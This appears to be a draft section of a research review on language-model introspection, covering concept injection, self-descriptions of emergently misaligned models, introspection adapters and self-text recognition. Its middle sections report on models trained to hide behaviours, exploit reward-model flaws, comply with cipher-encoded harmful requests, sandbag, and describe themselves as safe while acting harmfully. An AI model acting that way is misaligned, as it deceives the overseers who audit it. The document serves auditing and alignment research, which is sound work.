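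The speaker account depends on whose thought is being reported. The experimenter disturbs the network, but in the story, only what the narrator describes has happened to Bob. If a character has access only to his own states, and the story determines those states, then Bob is right by definition when he reports an injected thought, and his report can't be a false positive. This makes the account difficult to test with a purely fictional speaker. The user who reports in the reversed format is a better case, because the dialogue addresses him as the one who received the injection.

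These results also come from only one model, and the experiment's settings favour the standard format. The researchers recorded each concept's vector in the chat template, just before the assistant's reply, and chose the layer and strength that gave the best overall result for their standard task. The user character might have done better with a vector recorded in a user's turn, or with an injection a few layers earlier.

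The formats change how the dialogue is laid out and who is supposed to be talking, but none of them gives the speaker a personality, such as that of a pirate, a librarian or a dragon. Bob and the figure in the story are both AIs.

### Noticing a thought or noticing odd text

A model might detect injections without direct access to its activations. An injected bread vector makes the model predict text about bread, so a researcher's question about thoughts seems out of place, and the model could infer that someone has interfered. Similarly, a person who suddenly found every newspaper surprising might suspect that something had happened to him without being able to feel what it was.

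Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this probability matching. Macar and colleagues report that the two replicated concept injection in open models and found that probability matching could explain only some of the models' success. The two also found that models often detected a disturbance and then made up the concept.

Comparing first-person and third-person questions can help separate inference from direct access. In the first-person condition, the experimenter injects a concept and asks whether the model itself has an injected thought. In the third-person condition, she injects the same concept but asks whether another model, whose conversation appears in the prompt, has one. A model that reacts only to odd-looking text should suspect the other model about as often as itself, because the text looks odd in both conditions. A model with direct access should say "yes" more often about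 itself.

Even a clear difference would leave doubt about direct access, because the two questions also differ in wording. Without an injection, a model may already be much closer to saying "yes" to one question than to the other, so the same injection could change one answer and not the other. Post-training has also taught models a standard denial for questions about their own thoughts, which they don't need for questions about someone else's. An experimenter would have to make the two questions equally likely to get a "yes" without an injection, and preferably use several wordings of each.

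Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett raise a more general worry, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention can cause both an internal state and a correct report of it without the state causing the report. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider detection the best existing test against this, because there is no obvious way for a bread vector to produce the claim that somebody has planted a thought.

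If a model could detect an injected concept without identifying it, a pirate character might correctly notice that something had disturbed the network but, having no access to what it was, report a thought about rum. The no-access account predicts that guess, but the pirate would still have passed the detection part of the test, which an outsider can't pass.

### Hidden detection

A speaker can also deny an injected concept that the network has detected. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which denied in its written replies that anything had happened. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last one. They found clear signs of detection in the middle of the network, but the final layers weakened these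 signs before the model answered.

The experiment is also unusual in that, according to Macar and colleagues, the vector is present only in the first turn of the conversation and the question comes in the second. The model has to rely on what it has retained from the earlier text, so a continuing push towards one answer can't explain its success.

What the prompt says about introspection strongly affects how often the model detects an injected concept. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model accurate information about how a network like it might introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model also became better at telling apart nine possible concepts. The information its answers carried about which concept had been injected rose from 0.62 to 1.05 bits, which shows that the new prompt did more than make the model readier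 to say "yes". Perfect identification would be 3.17 bits, so most of the answers must still have been unreliable.

Longer explanations don't always help. Macar and colleagues tried a prompt that described injected thoughts as strong associations, or as something on the tip of the tongue, and it raised false positives and lowered detection in both of their models. Requiring answers in a rigid format made detection collapse in Gemma but not in a larger Qwen model. Weakening a model's trained tendency to refuse raises detection.

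A pirate prompt also changes the context, so it could lower detection without affecting what the network has registered. Comparing a long prompt full of nautical details with a short standard one would therefore be unfair.

Measuring the middle layers would allow a more precise conclusion. If the signs of detection are equally clear with the pirate and the Assistant, but only the Assistant reports the thought, then the network has registered it in both cases and the difference lies in what reaches the answer. If the signs are weaker with the pirate, the role has affected detection itself. The first result would be consistent with the network account as a claim about what the network registers, but would count against it as a claim about what every speaker can use, unless a better prompt led the pirate to report the thought.

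### Giving the speaker a personality

Nobody appears to have published an injection test with characters set up by a system prompt, such as the pirate and the librarian. The closest results come from models whose manner or attitude was changed by training.

Lindsey also tested versions of several Claude models with the same base model as the released ones but different post-training, designed to avoid refusals. He wanted to separate what the models could do from the demeanour of the character that post-training gave them. Some older released models were reluctant to take part in such exercises, and their less reluctant versions did better. But some of these versions also reported injections that had not happened.

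Macar and colleagues changed narrower traits by using DPO to train five open models on sets of about 1,000 pairs of replies, one set at a time. Models trained to speak with emotion claimed more injected thoughts, but their false positives also rose sharply. Models trained to hedge showed no change. When the preferred replies acknowledged some functional counterpart to human feelings and the rejected ones denied having any, all five models improved on their original versions at an injection strength of 2, and their false positives stayed near zero.

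A character's style and its beliefs about itself thus had different effects. An excitable pirate will probably report thoughts that aren't there, so any comparison with other characters has to subtract his false positives. A pirate who believes he has a mind may report real injections more often than an Assistant who has learned to deny having one. He could even do better than the Assistant. None of the four accounts predicts this without allowing for differences in willingness to report. However, these models had new weights, so the results are only a guide to what a system prompt might do.

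A direct test would give the same model, with its weights fixed, several system prompts for different characters. One would be for the Assistant and would match the others in length and in information about injections. The experimenter would also ask the Assistant to answer in pirate slang without becoming a pirate. If slang alone lowers the detection rate, a lower rate for the pirate would be only weak evidence about that character's access to the model's internal states.

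The standard question needs rewriting because it addresses the model as a language model, which encourages it to answer as the Assistant again. A researcher could tell the pirate that a sorcerer sometimes puts thoughts into his head, then ask whether he notices one. The researcher would also have to ask the Assistant about the sorcerer for comparison, since a fanciful question may encourage fanciful answers, as the story format did.

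The grading would also need to change. Macar and colleagues told their grader to reject replies that suggest a physical object instead of a thought. A pirate who says he smells bread on the wind would fail, although that might be his natural way to report an injected concept. A choice among several named concepts would avoid the problem. So would the forced version of the question, provided that the pirate's reply starts with "Aye".

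Each character also needs its own trials without an injection, worded exactly like the injection trials, because false positives can depend on details that are easy to overlook. In Gemma, the false positive rate is 0% for trials numbered 1 to 10, but if the question begins with "Trial 30", the model reliably claims to detect a thought about apples.

The two-turn design of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues would allow a more interesting experiment, in which the speaker changes between the injection and the question. The experimenter injects the concept of bread while the Assistant is talking, removes the vector, and then asks the pirate whether anything odd happened earlier in the conversation. If the network account is right, the pirate should be able to report the injection, because its traces are still in the activations that the network carries over. If the speaker account is right, the thought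 was the Assistant's, and the pirate should know nothing about it. The pirate might also fail because he is bad at the task, so the experimenter would inject concepts during the pirate's own earlier turns and ask him about those too.

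## Describing fine-tuned dispositions in character

A disposition acquired in fine-tuning is part of the weights, unlike an injected concept, which an experimenter can remove at any moment. The disposition is therefore present whichever character is speaking, though some characters may not act on it. Behavioural self-awareness is the ability to describe such a disposition correctly, as Betley and colleagues' risk-seeking models did. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this ability unreliable in models not trained to describe themselves.

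A correct description shows that the model has information that isn't in the prompt. It doesn't show that the model has privileged access to its disposition, because a person who read hundreds of risky choices in the training data would also guess that the model favors risky options. That person might not predict emergent misalignment, though, because the training data is narrow and the resulting malicious behavior is broad.

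### Harmful models that call themselves harmful

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made three sizes of GPT-4.1 harmful by fine-tuning them on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. They then tried to undo this by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

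At each stage, they measured three things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- *Harmfulness.* The model answered each of 320 provocative prompts ten times, and a judge model scored the answers. Only the most harmful of the ten counted.
- *Intentions.* The model chose between a benign and a harmful course of action in short hypothetical scenarios.
- *Self-assessment.* The model said whether it was harmless or harmful by choosing a word, giving a number, rating a statement, or answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait.

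The language format is the cleverest of these because the model has to use its description of itself to make a separate decision, so it can't pass by reciting a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant.

The original models scored close to zero. The other averages, over the three sizes, were as follows:

| Model | Harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
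| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Then on correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Then on secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The models' self-assessed harmfulness rose when they became harmful and fell when they were retrained. Across fifteen versions of the models, its rank correlation with their actual harmfulness was 0.79. A list of wrong capitals does not describe the model as harmful, so the models were not simply repeating a sentence from their training.

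Self-assessments tracked the models' behavior less well when the models were retrained on correct trivia. Self-assessed harmfulness fell by about three quarters, but actual harmfulness fell by only about two fifths. The largest model's harmfulness dropped from 0.80 to 0.18. The two smaller models stayed considerably more harmful than their self-descriptions suggested, so a developer relying on those descriptions would have overestimated how well the retraining had worked. The smallest model trained on code was slightly more harmful after retraining than before (0.23 against 0.21).

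The models' self-assessments may be more accurate than they appear, because the harmfulness score keeps the worst of ten answers, while the self-assessment is an average. A model that gives nine decent answers and one vile one is not obviously wrong to call itself mostly harmless. The comparison would be fairer if both measures concerned the typical answer, or if the experimenters asked the model about its worst answer.

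The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems. The fifteen versions fall into three groups (original, damaged and retrained), and any measure that rises with the damage and falls with the retraining will correlate well with harmfulness across them. The evidence would be stronger if a model's self-description predicted how harmful it was compared with others in its own group.

### Harmful models that call themselves safe

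How well a model's description of itself matches its conduct depends on the training data. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets: risky financial advice, bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice.

Weckauff and her co-authors gave each model descriptions of two AI systems, one plainly decent and one plainly harmful, and asked which it resembled more. The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the harmful system in 96% to 100% of trials. This choice was accurate, since these models gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to between 87% and 93% of the test questions. The researchers call them *coherent-persona* models.

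The other three models chose the decent system every time. Yet in ten tries at each question, the model trained on insecure code gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, the legal model to 92% and the security model to 97%. These three are the *inverted-persona* models. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division less sharply. It chose the harmful system in 95% of trials after training on financial advice, 81% after sports advice and 76% after medical advice. It chose the decent system in 99% of trials after training on code, 90% after security and 86% after law.

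In another test, the models saw one of their own answers next to an invented one and chose the one they were more likely to write. One answer in each pair was harmful and the other harmless. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful, so it usually picked the harmless answer, whether or not it had written it. The financial model chose 99% of its own harmful answers but did no better than chance on its harmless ones. Both models seem to have chosen the answer that fit their self-image.

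I would not take the word "inverted" too literally, however.

On the graded self-assessment, these models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code gave itself a similar score, 0.36, which Vaugrante and colleagues counted as self-awareness. A model that rates itself one third harmful will choose the decent system when given only two options, so some of the disagreement between the two studies may come from the question format.

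Weckauff and colleagues also report a preliminary analysis of activations. In every model, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment, which they take as a sign that the network encodes the two separately. They may be right, but two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so the result is weak evidence of separate encoding.

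Further training provided better evidence that conduct and self-description can change separately. When the experimenters trained a model to claim consciousness and then trained it on the harmful advice, it described itself as more misaligned than a model trained only on the advice, but its share of harmful answers was almost the same. When they reversed the order, both self-reported misalignment and harmful answers fell. Training the model to *deny* consciousness after the harmful advice reduced harmful answers by a comparable amount, so the claim to be conscious can't be the whole explanation. Both consciousness datasets remind the model that it is an AI assistant, which may have restored some of its earlier character.

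### What a malicious character would say

The persona selection model offers a simple explanation of the coherent models: the Assistant has become malicious, and a malicious character gives malicious answers when asked about itself. Weckauff and her co-authors point out that such a model needs no access to its internal states to give these answers. Its confession is behaviour in character, as its bad advice is.

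On this reading, the no-access account explains the confessions but does not easily explain the denials. If a single malicious character produced both the advice and the self-description, the legal and security models should have confessed too. Their training may have strengthened the traits behind the harmful answers but not those behind the self-description. Alternatively, bad legal advice may look more like incompetence than malice, and an incompetent adviser sincerely thinks he is helping. Nobody knows yet which property of the data matters.

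The network account has the opposite difficulty. If the network contains information about its own behavior, and any willing character can report it, then the inverted models' failure to do so needs explaining. A plausible explanation is that developers teach models to call themselves safe and helpful during post-training, and the new training may not have overwritten that habit. But then a correct self-description from an ordinary model is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since the model would have given the same description even if it were false.

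Questioning the model while it plays an assigned character would help explain its confession, but neither study did this. An experimenter could have the model trained on bad financial advice play a careful accountant, then ask the accountant how the same model behaves with no role set. If the confession was part of playing a malicious role, the accountant has no reason to repeat it. If the network has knowledge that any character can use, the accountant should warn the user about the default model. The experimenter would also have to test the accountant's own advice, because the malice may have spread to that character.

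### Training a model to confess

Shenoy and her colleagues tried to train models to describe themselves reliably. They used a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a network or remove without changing its other weights. An *introspection adapter* makes a fine-tuned model state the behavior it has learned.

To build it, they started from one model *M*, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and made hundreds of variants. Each variant *M* + Δ<sub>i</sub> had its own implanted behaviour. One mentioned tidal pools in any context, another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and a third played down fire risks. The researchers then trained a single adapter *A* on all the variants at once. For a question *x* such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" and a correct confession *y*, training minimised the average of

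−log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p* is the probability under *M* + Δ<sub>i</sub> + *A*.

The behaviour Δ<sub>i</sub> stayed fixed and only the adapter *A* changed. The same question had a different right answer for each variant, so the adapter had to make the answer depend on Δ<sub>i</sub> rather than learn a single confession. Preference training then taught the adapter to favour accurate confessions over invented ones.

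The adapter worked well on held-out variants of the kinds of behaviour seen in training. With the adapter, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model described them correctly 77.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Without it, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with undesirable hidden behaviours, was a harder test because its makers had trained the models not to admit to them. An automated investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time when it could use the adapter, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads activations or weights. The adapter described the right behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but this overstates its usefulness, since an auditor who doesn't know the answer must also pick the correct description out of many false ones.

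Other tests show what kind of thing the adapter can bring out:

- *A model with a hidden aim.* One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in how a reward model scores answers. With the adapter it admitted 16 of 52, compared with 2 without it. It never said that it was trying to please the reward model, which was the point of all the habits.
- *Encrypted requests.* Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. A summary of the adapter's answers identified the missing refusals in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine. It never mentioned the cipher.
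- *Feigned incompetence.* On two models trained to hide their abilities, 33% of the adapter's answers described something of the sort. On comparable models that did not hide their abilities, 15.8% did.

The missing cipher bears on the question of who is reporting. Shenoy and her co-authors explain that the names of the ciphers appeared only in the user's messages, so the network never learned to write them as part of the Assistant's behaviour. The adapter brought out what the network had learned to do in the Assistant's turn. This would fit an account on which self-knowledge belongs to the Assistant, but a simpler explanation is that text the network never had to predict leaves little in the weights for any character to report.

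### False confessions

An adapter trained on hundreds of confessions also produces false ones, and Shenoy and her colleagues list the high false positive rate as a limitation. The problem is worst when they attach the adapter to the original model *M*, which then often reports habits from the adapter's training set as its own.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found uneven results when they applied an introspection adapter to eight fine-tuned versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The adapter scored 1.00 on a model that slipped French phrases into its English replies, but 0.00 on a model that switched to French altogether. At least 99% of the second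 model's answers described some other habit that it didn't have. For the model that slipped in French phrases, changing only the technical settings of the original fine-tuning reduced the adapter's coverage from near-perfect to almost none.

Across all eight models, 59% of the adapter's answers confidently described the wrong behaviour, so a confession from such a model is weak evidence by itself.

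### Whose knowledge the adapter reports

Shenoy and her co-authors believe that the adapter draws out a latent ability rather than teaching a new one, because much smaller changes to the model also improve its descriptions. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, an adapter of the smallest possible rank at a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding one fixed vector at one layer, the same for every variant and every question, multiplied the rate of correct descriptions by 2.38. A fixed vector can't contain descriptions of a hundred different habits, so information about each habit must already have been in the network, in a form that its later layers could put into words.

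That argument shows that the information was accessible, but not that the network was using it to represent itself. The adapter might resemble the thermometer in Song and colleagues' example, which makes a true report possible without introspection. Shenoy and her colleagues leave this open and don't claim that their adapters achieve introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

One result suggests that the adapter mostly helps the model report new behaviours. The model described a hidden behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when that behaviour was added after the adapter was trained, but in only 8% to 10% when it had been in the starting model all along. Without the adapter, the rate for these older behaviours was zero, so the adapter does more than detect differences from the starting model. But most of what one would like to know about the Assistant is also older, since its character was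 in the model before any adapter was trained.

A single vector that gets a model to disclose its fine-tuned dispositions also looks much like a persona vector. If it is one, the adapter may work by changing which character the model speaks as.

### Spies, comedians and cavemen

A small follow-up in August 2026 tested this idea on Llama 3.3 70B without any new training. The experimenters steered the published adapter and some of the published variants with implanted quirks, using the Assistant Axis and role vectors that Lu and colleagues had released for the same model.

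Steering along the Assistant Axis did not help in either direction, with or without the adapter. Steering away from the Assistant made the adapter's confessions less accurate, but it also made the text less coherent.

The experimenters then tried individual roles. They expected an auditor, a witness or a psychologist to bring out confessions, and a spy, an amnesiac or a caveman to suppress them. With the adapter attached, no role improved detection, and the caveman lowered it by 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were surprised that, with the adapter removed, steering towards the spy detected the quirks about as often as the adapter did, and sometimes more often. Steering towards a comedian did the same.

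If this result holds up, it counts against a simple form of the Assistant account, because a model steered into another role described habits that the default Assistant mostly did not mention. It would also fit the network account fairly well, because the spy vector came from answers unrelated to quirks and so could not have carried information about them.

The experiment covered only one model and a selection of its variants, and the experimenters call the results preliminary. The caveman may also have failed because of its language, since a character who can only speak in riddles will do badly in any test scored by a literal-minded judge. One variant wrote as though debating invisible opponents, and under the caveman vector it called itself a spirit that wrestles with doubt and argues with unseen adversaries. The judge rejected this description, though a more generous one might have accepted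 it.

The spy's success may have the opposite flaw. One variant had learned to structure every explanation as a circular journey that ends where it began. Under the spy vector, it said that it liked conversations to feel like a journey and return to their starting point, and it closed by remarking that the conversation had come full circle. This answer describes the quirk but also displays it. A model that always writes about journeys will do so when describing itself too, so a judge looking for the word "journey" will find it.

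A talkative spy may also name the right habit more often because it claims more habits. To test this, the experimenters would need to steer the original model, which has none of the habits, towards the spy and count how often it claims each one. They did show that false confessions don't depend on the adapter. When they supplied the opening words of a reply, the original model claimed a habit it did not have, with or without the adapter.

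### Describing a habit and displaying it

Lindsey's conditions for introspection exclude reports that a model could base on its own earlier words. The journey example raises a related problem within a single answer. If a model trained to reply in French answers a question about itself with "*Je réponds en français*", the sentence is true, but the model would have answered in French anyway.

Kutsyk and Zieliński ran into this problem because their own method encourages it. They train a separate reporting adapter for each model, using that model's training data. They first find a direction *v* for the acquired behaviour, by subtracting the network's average activations on neutral prompts from those on the training prompts. The adapter then learns to keep this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. The training loss is

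*L* = *L*<sub>CE</sub> + *λ*<sub>A</sub>*L*<sub>A</sub> + *λ*<sub>S</sub>*L*<sub>S</sub>.

The term *L*<sub>CE</sub> keeps the replies in the form of ordinary self-descriptions, and *L*<sub>A</sub> penalises activations that are not similar enough to *v*. With only these two terms, the model may start to enact the behaviour, for example by answering in French. The last term, *L*<sub>S</sub>, is meant to prevent this.

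To construct *L*<sub>S</sub>, they wrote 168 pairs of answers with the same content. One answer in each pair mentions an attribute in plain English and the other performs it. The attributes included languages, formats and three personas. The average difference in activations between the two answers gives a direction from performing to mentioning, and *L*<sub>S</sub> penalises the model when its activations fall too far towards performing.

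The judges put answers that perform the behaviour without describing it into a separate category, called leaked behaviour. Leaked and incoherent answers together made up less than 6% of the answers that failed to describe the target behaviour. The average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and confident descriptions of the wrong behaviour fell from 59% to 29% of answers.

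This method is a weaker test of self-knowledge than the introspection adapter because it supplies part of the answer. Keeping the direction for French active and asking the model what is unusual about itself is close to injecting the concept of French and asking the model to name that concept. The model's training also used replies that began by admitting to something unusual, which resembles the forced version of the injection test.

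Two results suggest that the reports still do more than paraphrase the training data. The experimenters saved a model at five points while it was learning to switch to French at a trigger. The model described the habit correctly on at most 8% of the questions when it had barely learned it, and on more than half once it had mostly learned it. The data were the same throughout, so the reports followed what the network had learned. The second result is that a model trained only to answer trivia falsely often said, correctly, that it tended to say untrue things in general. A judge model classed 420 of 500 answers as broad in this way. It would be useful to check that figure with human or other independent raters, since raters upheld only about 30% of the judge's "broad" labels across the settings they examined.

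When a model plays a character, distinguishing between mentioning a trait and performing it matters more than the hit rates. A role affects how every sentence is phrased, so a trait that overlaps with the role will appear in the character's self-description even without introspection. A model trained to exaggerate will exaggerate when it describes itself as a comedian. A model trained to take risks may boast of its daring as a pirate because boasting is part of the role, and a judge will credit it with self-knowledge.

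An experimenter could avoid much of this by choosing habits unrelated to the role, such as a preference for the cheapest house in any list. She would then question each character in a format where the answer can't display the habit, such as a choice among ten named habits or a reply in one of two languages. Asking the same questions of the characters as played by the original model would show how often each one falsely claims to have the habit. If the pirate reports a preference for cheap houses only when the model has been trained to have it, his answer reflects information that came from neither the prompt nor the popular image of pirates.

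---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* The researcher left you to decide whether the ICLR copy of Betley and co-authors (S2) may be used, because the tool had refused the paper with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere. I found no decision, so I used nothing from S2. The section therefore lacks their main numbers and the persona experiments requested in the brief. If you clear the source, they belong after the opening two paragraphs. One sentence under "Harmful models that call themselves safe" is in the first person ("I would not take the word…"). I suggest changing it to "The word 'inverted' may be too strong, however."

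## Recognising one's own text in character

Recognising one's own text is only indirect evidence of introspection. A model speaking as a pirate can judge whether it wrote a paragraph by looking for words like "Arr" and "matey", as any other reader could. By contrast, if the pirate was trained to prefer cheap houses, that preference appears nowhere in the conversation, so the model can't find it by rereading the text.

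A network's recognition of its own text is still some evidence of introspection, because the network has information that other readers lack. It computes a probability for every token it reads, and these probabilities should be higher for text it wrote than for text by someone else. If a judgement of authorship relies on these probabilities, it depends on the network's current processing, and an outsider could reproduce it only with a copy of the network or something very similar.

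Researchers disagree about how well models recognise their own text even when the models speak as the Assistant. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, found that a small Llama chat model reliably told its own text from human text, while its base model did not. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion with ten larger models. Each model read 1,000 texts, 100 of them its own, and said whether it had written each one. On average, the models were right 82.1% of the time on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500, whereas always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they did no better than chance, and on the longer texts 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT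 or Claude model.

The results can be reconciled. Ten chat models write more like one another than like a person, and a model must also know its own name to pick itself from a list. GPT-5 once ruled itself out, reasoning that GPT-5 had not been released yet. In one case in the yes-or-no task, it leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty seemed unwise. A model can therefore fail these tests because it doesn't know its name or because it is cautious, so a measure that doesn't require an answer is useful.

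### Entropy and surprise

G. and Lindsey used such a measure, the entropy of the network's output:

*H* = −Σ<sub>v</sub> *p*<sub>v</sub> log *p*<sub>v</sub>

Here *p*<sub>v</sub> is the probability that the next token is *v*, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "aye" and "yes". If the network gives each a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it gives "aye" 90% and "yes" 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If it is certain, the entropy is zero.

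Surprise is a different quantity, *S* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that comes next. In the 90% case, "aye" has a surprise of 0.11 nats and "yes" has 2.30. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the network gives each one. If the network gives one token most of the probability and a different token comes next, entropy is low and surprise is high.

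The main finding is that a chat model's entropy is three to four times lower on its own text than on other text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 on web pages. Web pages differ from chat replies in much more than authorship, so a fairer comparison had five chat models from different developers answer the same 20 questions and read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was smaller, at 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and essentially zero for those with about two billion.

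The assistant's turns in a conversation could have lower entropy because of their role or because of who wrote them, since a small Qwen model had written the user's turns. G. and Lindsey separated the two explanations by measuring Llama's entropy on the same answers in an assistant turn, in a user turn and as plain text. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant turn. Llama's base model had nearly the same entropy on all the answers, whoever had written them.

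Part of the explanation is that unsurprising input makes the next prediction more confident. The experimenters appended a single token, more or less probable, to a fixed text and measured how the entropy changed. The change approximately followed

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a* · (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*.

A token that is more surprising than expected raises the entropy, and a less surprising one lowers it. The sensitivity *a* was similar in chats and on web text. The constant *β* was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chats, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Steering the activations that represent surprise also changed the entropy, so the link is at least partly causal.

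They also found activations that represent the network's own entropy. Steering these across their whole range, almost a full nat, changed the actual entropy of chat replies by only 0.04 nats. The activations therefore track the network's confidence but have little effect on it. The experiment did not test whether any speaker can report what these activations represent.

"Recognition" is a strong word for this, because a network could become more confident on familiar text without representing anything like "I wrote this".

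### When the effect appears in training

G. and Lindsey measured the effect in OLMo-3 32B after each stage of training. The base model did not show it. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text when the text was in an assistant turn, but higher entropy in the other two formats. After DPO, entropy was lower on its own text in all formats. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, widened the gap, most of all outside the assistant turn.

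The result after supervised fine-tuning fits the Assistant account, because the advantage then depends on the Assistant's place in the conversation. The results from later stages fit the network account better. DPO was also the stage at which OLMo began to detect injected concepts, so the two abilities may have a common source, though this coincidence in one model is weak evidence for that. However, none of these formats changed the character, because text the Assistant wrote is still in the Assistant's voice when it appears in a user turn.

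### Pirates reading pirates

G. and Lindsey gave all five models the same system prompt, "pirate" in one experiment and "scientist" in another. Each model had lower entropy on its own pirate text than on the other models' pirate text, and the same was true of the scientist text. All the pirate texts shared the same manner, so the difference must come from the networks. Among tests of a model's own text, this is the best evidence for the network account. But the models did not report anything as pirates, so the result shows only that the information is available while the network is playing a pirate.

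In the next experiment, Llama alone wrote as eight personas, then read each text as each persona. Entropy was lower when the reading persona matched the writing persona, and lowest when both were the Assistant. Text from a different model also raised entropy, by an amount that depended on the pair of models. The pattern was much weaker in the base model.

Any predictor does better with the instructions that produced a text, so the advantage of matching personas does not by itself support the speaker account. A different model would also predict a pirate's words better after reading "You are a pirate". G. measured how long this advantage lasts. Llama played a pirate captain, a noir detective and a drill sergeant answering a question about looking at the stars, then reread each answer under the original prompt or a generic assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, its average surprise was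 two to three times as high with the generic prompt. By token 80, the difference had shrunk considerably. The network can infer the kind of character speaking from the text, so the prompt matters mostly at the beginning.

The Assistant's record low fits the Assistant account, but a simpler explanation is that developers have trained the network on far more text in this voice. Concentrated probabilities are only one of the forms of privilege listed in *what would it mean if assistants are privileged*, and they don't imply self-knowledge.

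### Noticing a planted opening

Entropy is not a self-report, so G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether it had written the beginning of its own reply. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written it instead, a technique called prefilling. The model had to answer a question, examine its answer and then give its judgement. A typical question was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and a typical prefill was "Haggis is".

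The model seems to choose a topic before it writes its first word. In 50 replies to each question of this kind, the chat model chose the same topic much more often than the base model did. A planted opening on another topic raised the chat model's entropy, presumably because it conflicted with what the model was about to say. In the five subject areas where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model assigned a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 to the verdict "prefilled".

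The experimenters then changed what the model had stored about the question. As a network reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it writes later tokens. The experimenters replaced the results stored for "Think of a food" with those from "Describe haggis", which matched the planted opening. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had freely chosen its own topic, swapping in the results from a question about a different topic could make it disown its answer in all eight areas they tried.

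The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was finished, just before the verdict. The model therefore appears to compare the answer with its stored results only when it has to give a verdict. This comparison doesn't depend on the activations for entropy and surprise. When the researchers added only the part of the change that lay along those activations, the verdict stayed the same, but adding the rest reversed it. A model could therefore lose the entropy effect in some role and still report planted text, or keep the effect and fail to report the text.

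G. and Lindsey interpret the stored results as the model's intention, and Lindsey had proposed a similar check of text against earlier intentions in Claude models. If they are right, checking text against an intention is much closer to introspection than recognising a style is. But the swap changes the model's record of the question as well as its intention. Someone who believed the question had been "Describe haggis" would find nothing odd about "Haggis is", and would be suspicious of an answer about pizza. A better test would change the planned topic without changing the model's record of the question.

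The model's explanations of its verdicts may also be unreliable. In one published transcript, it correctly flagged a planted opening about the colour blue, explaining that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". It did not mention what it had stored about the question, although the swaps suggest that its verdicts depend heavily on this.

All of these verdicts came from models speaking as the default Assistant. To test a model playing a pirate, an experimenter could insert openings into its replies that are in perfect pirate dialect but on a topic the pirate wouldn't have chosen. If the model notices that it didn't write them, the dialect can't have been the clue. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests eight models, includes a question that would suit this experiment because it doesn't mention attacks or tampering: "was every word in your previous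 turns actually written by you?"

### Whose turn the text is in

A model playing a pirate might also claim a text just because it appears in the pirate's turn. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the role label alone affects such claims. They placed short neutral descriptions that the tested models had not written in an assistant, user or system message, then asked the model who had written each one. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in an assistant message and at most 0.07 when it was in a user or system message.

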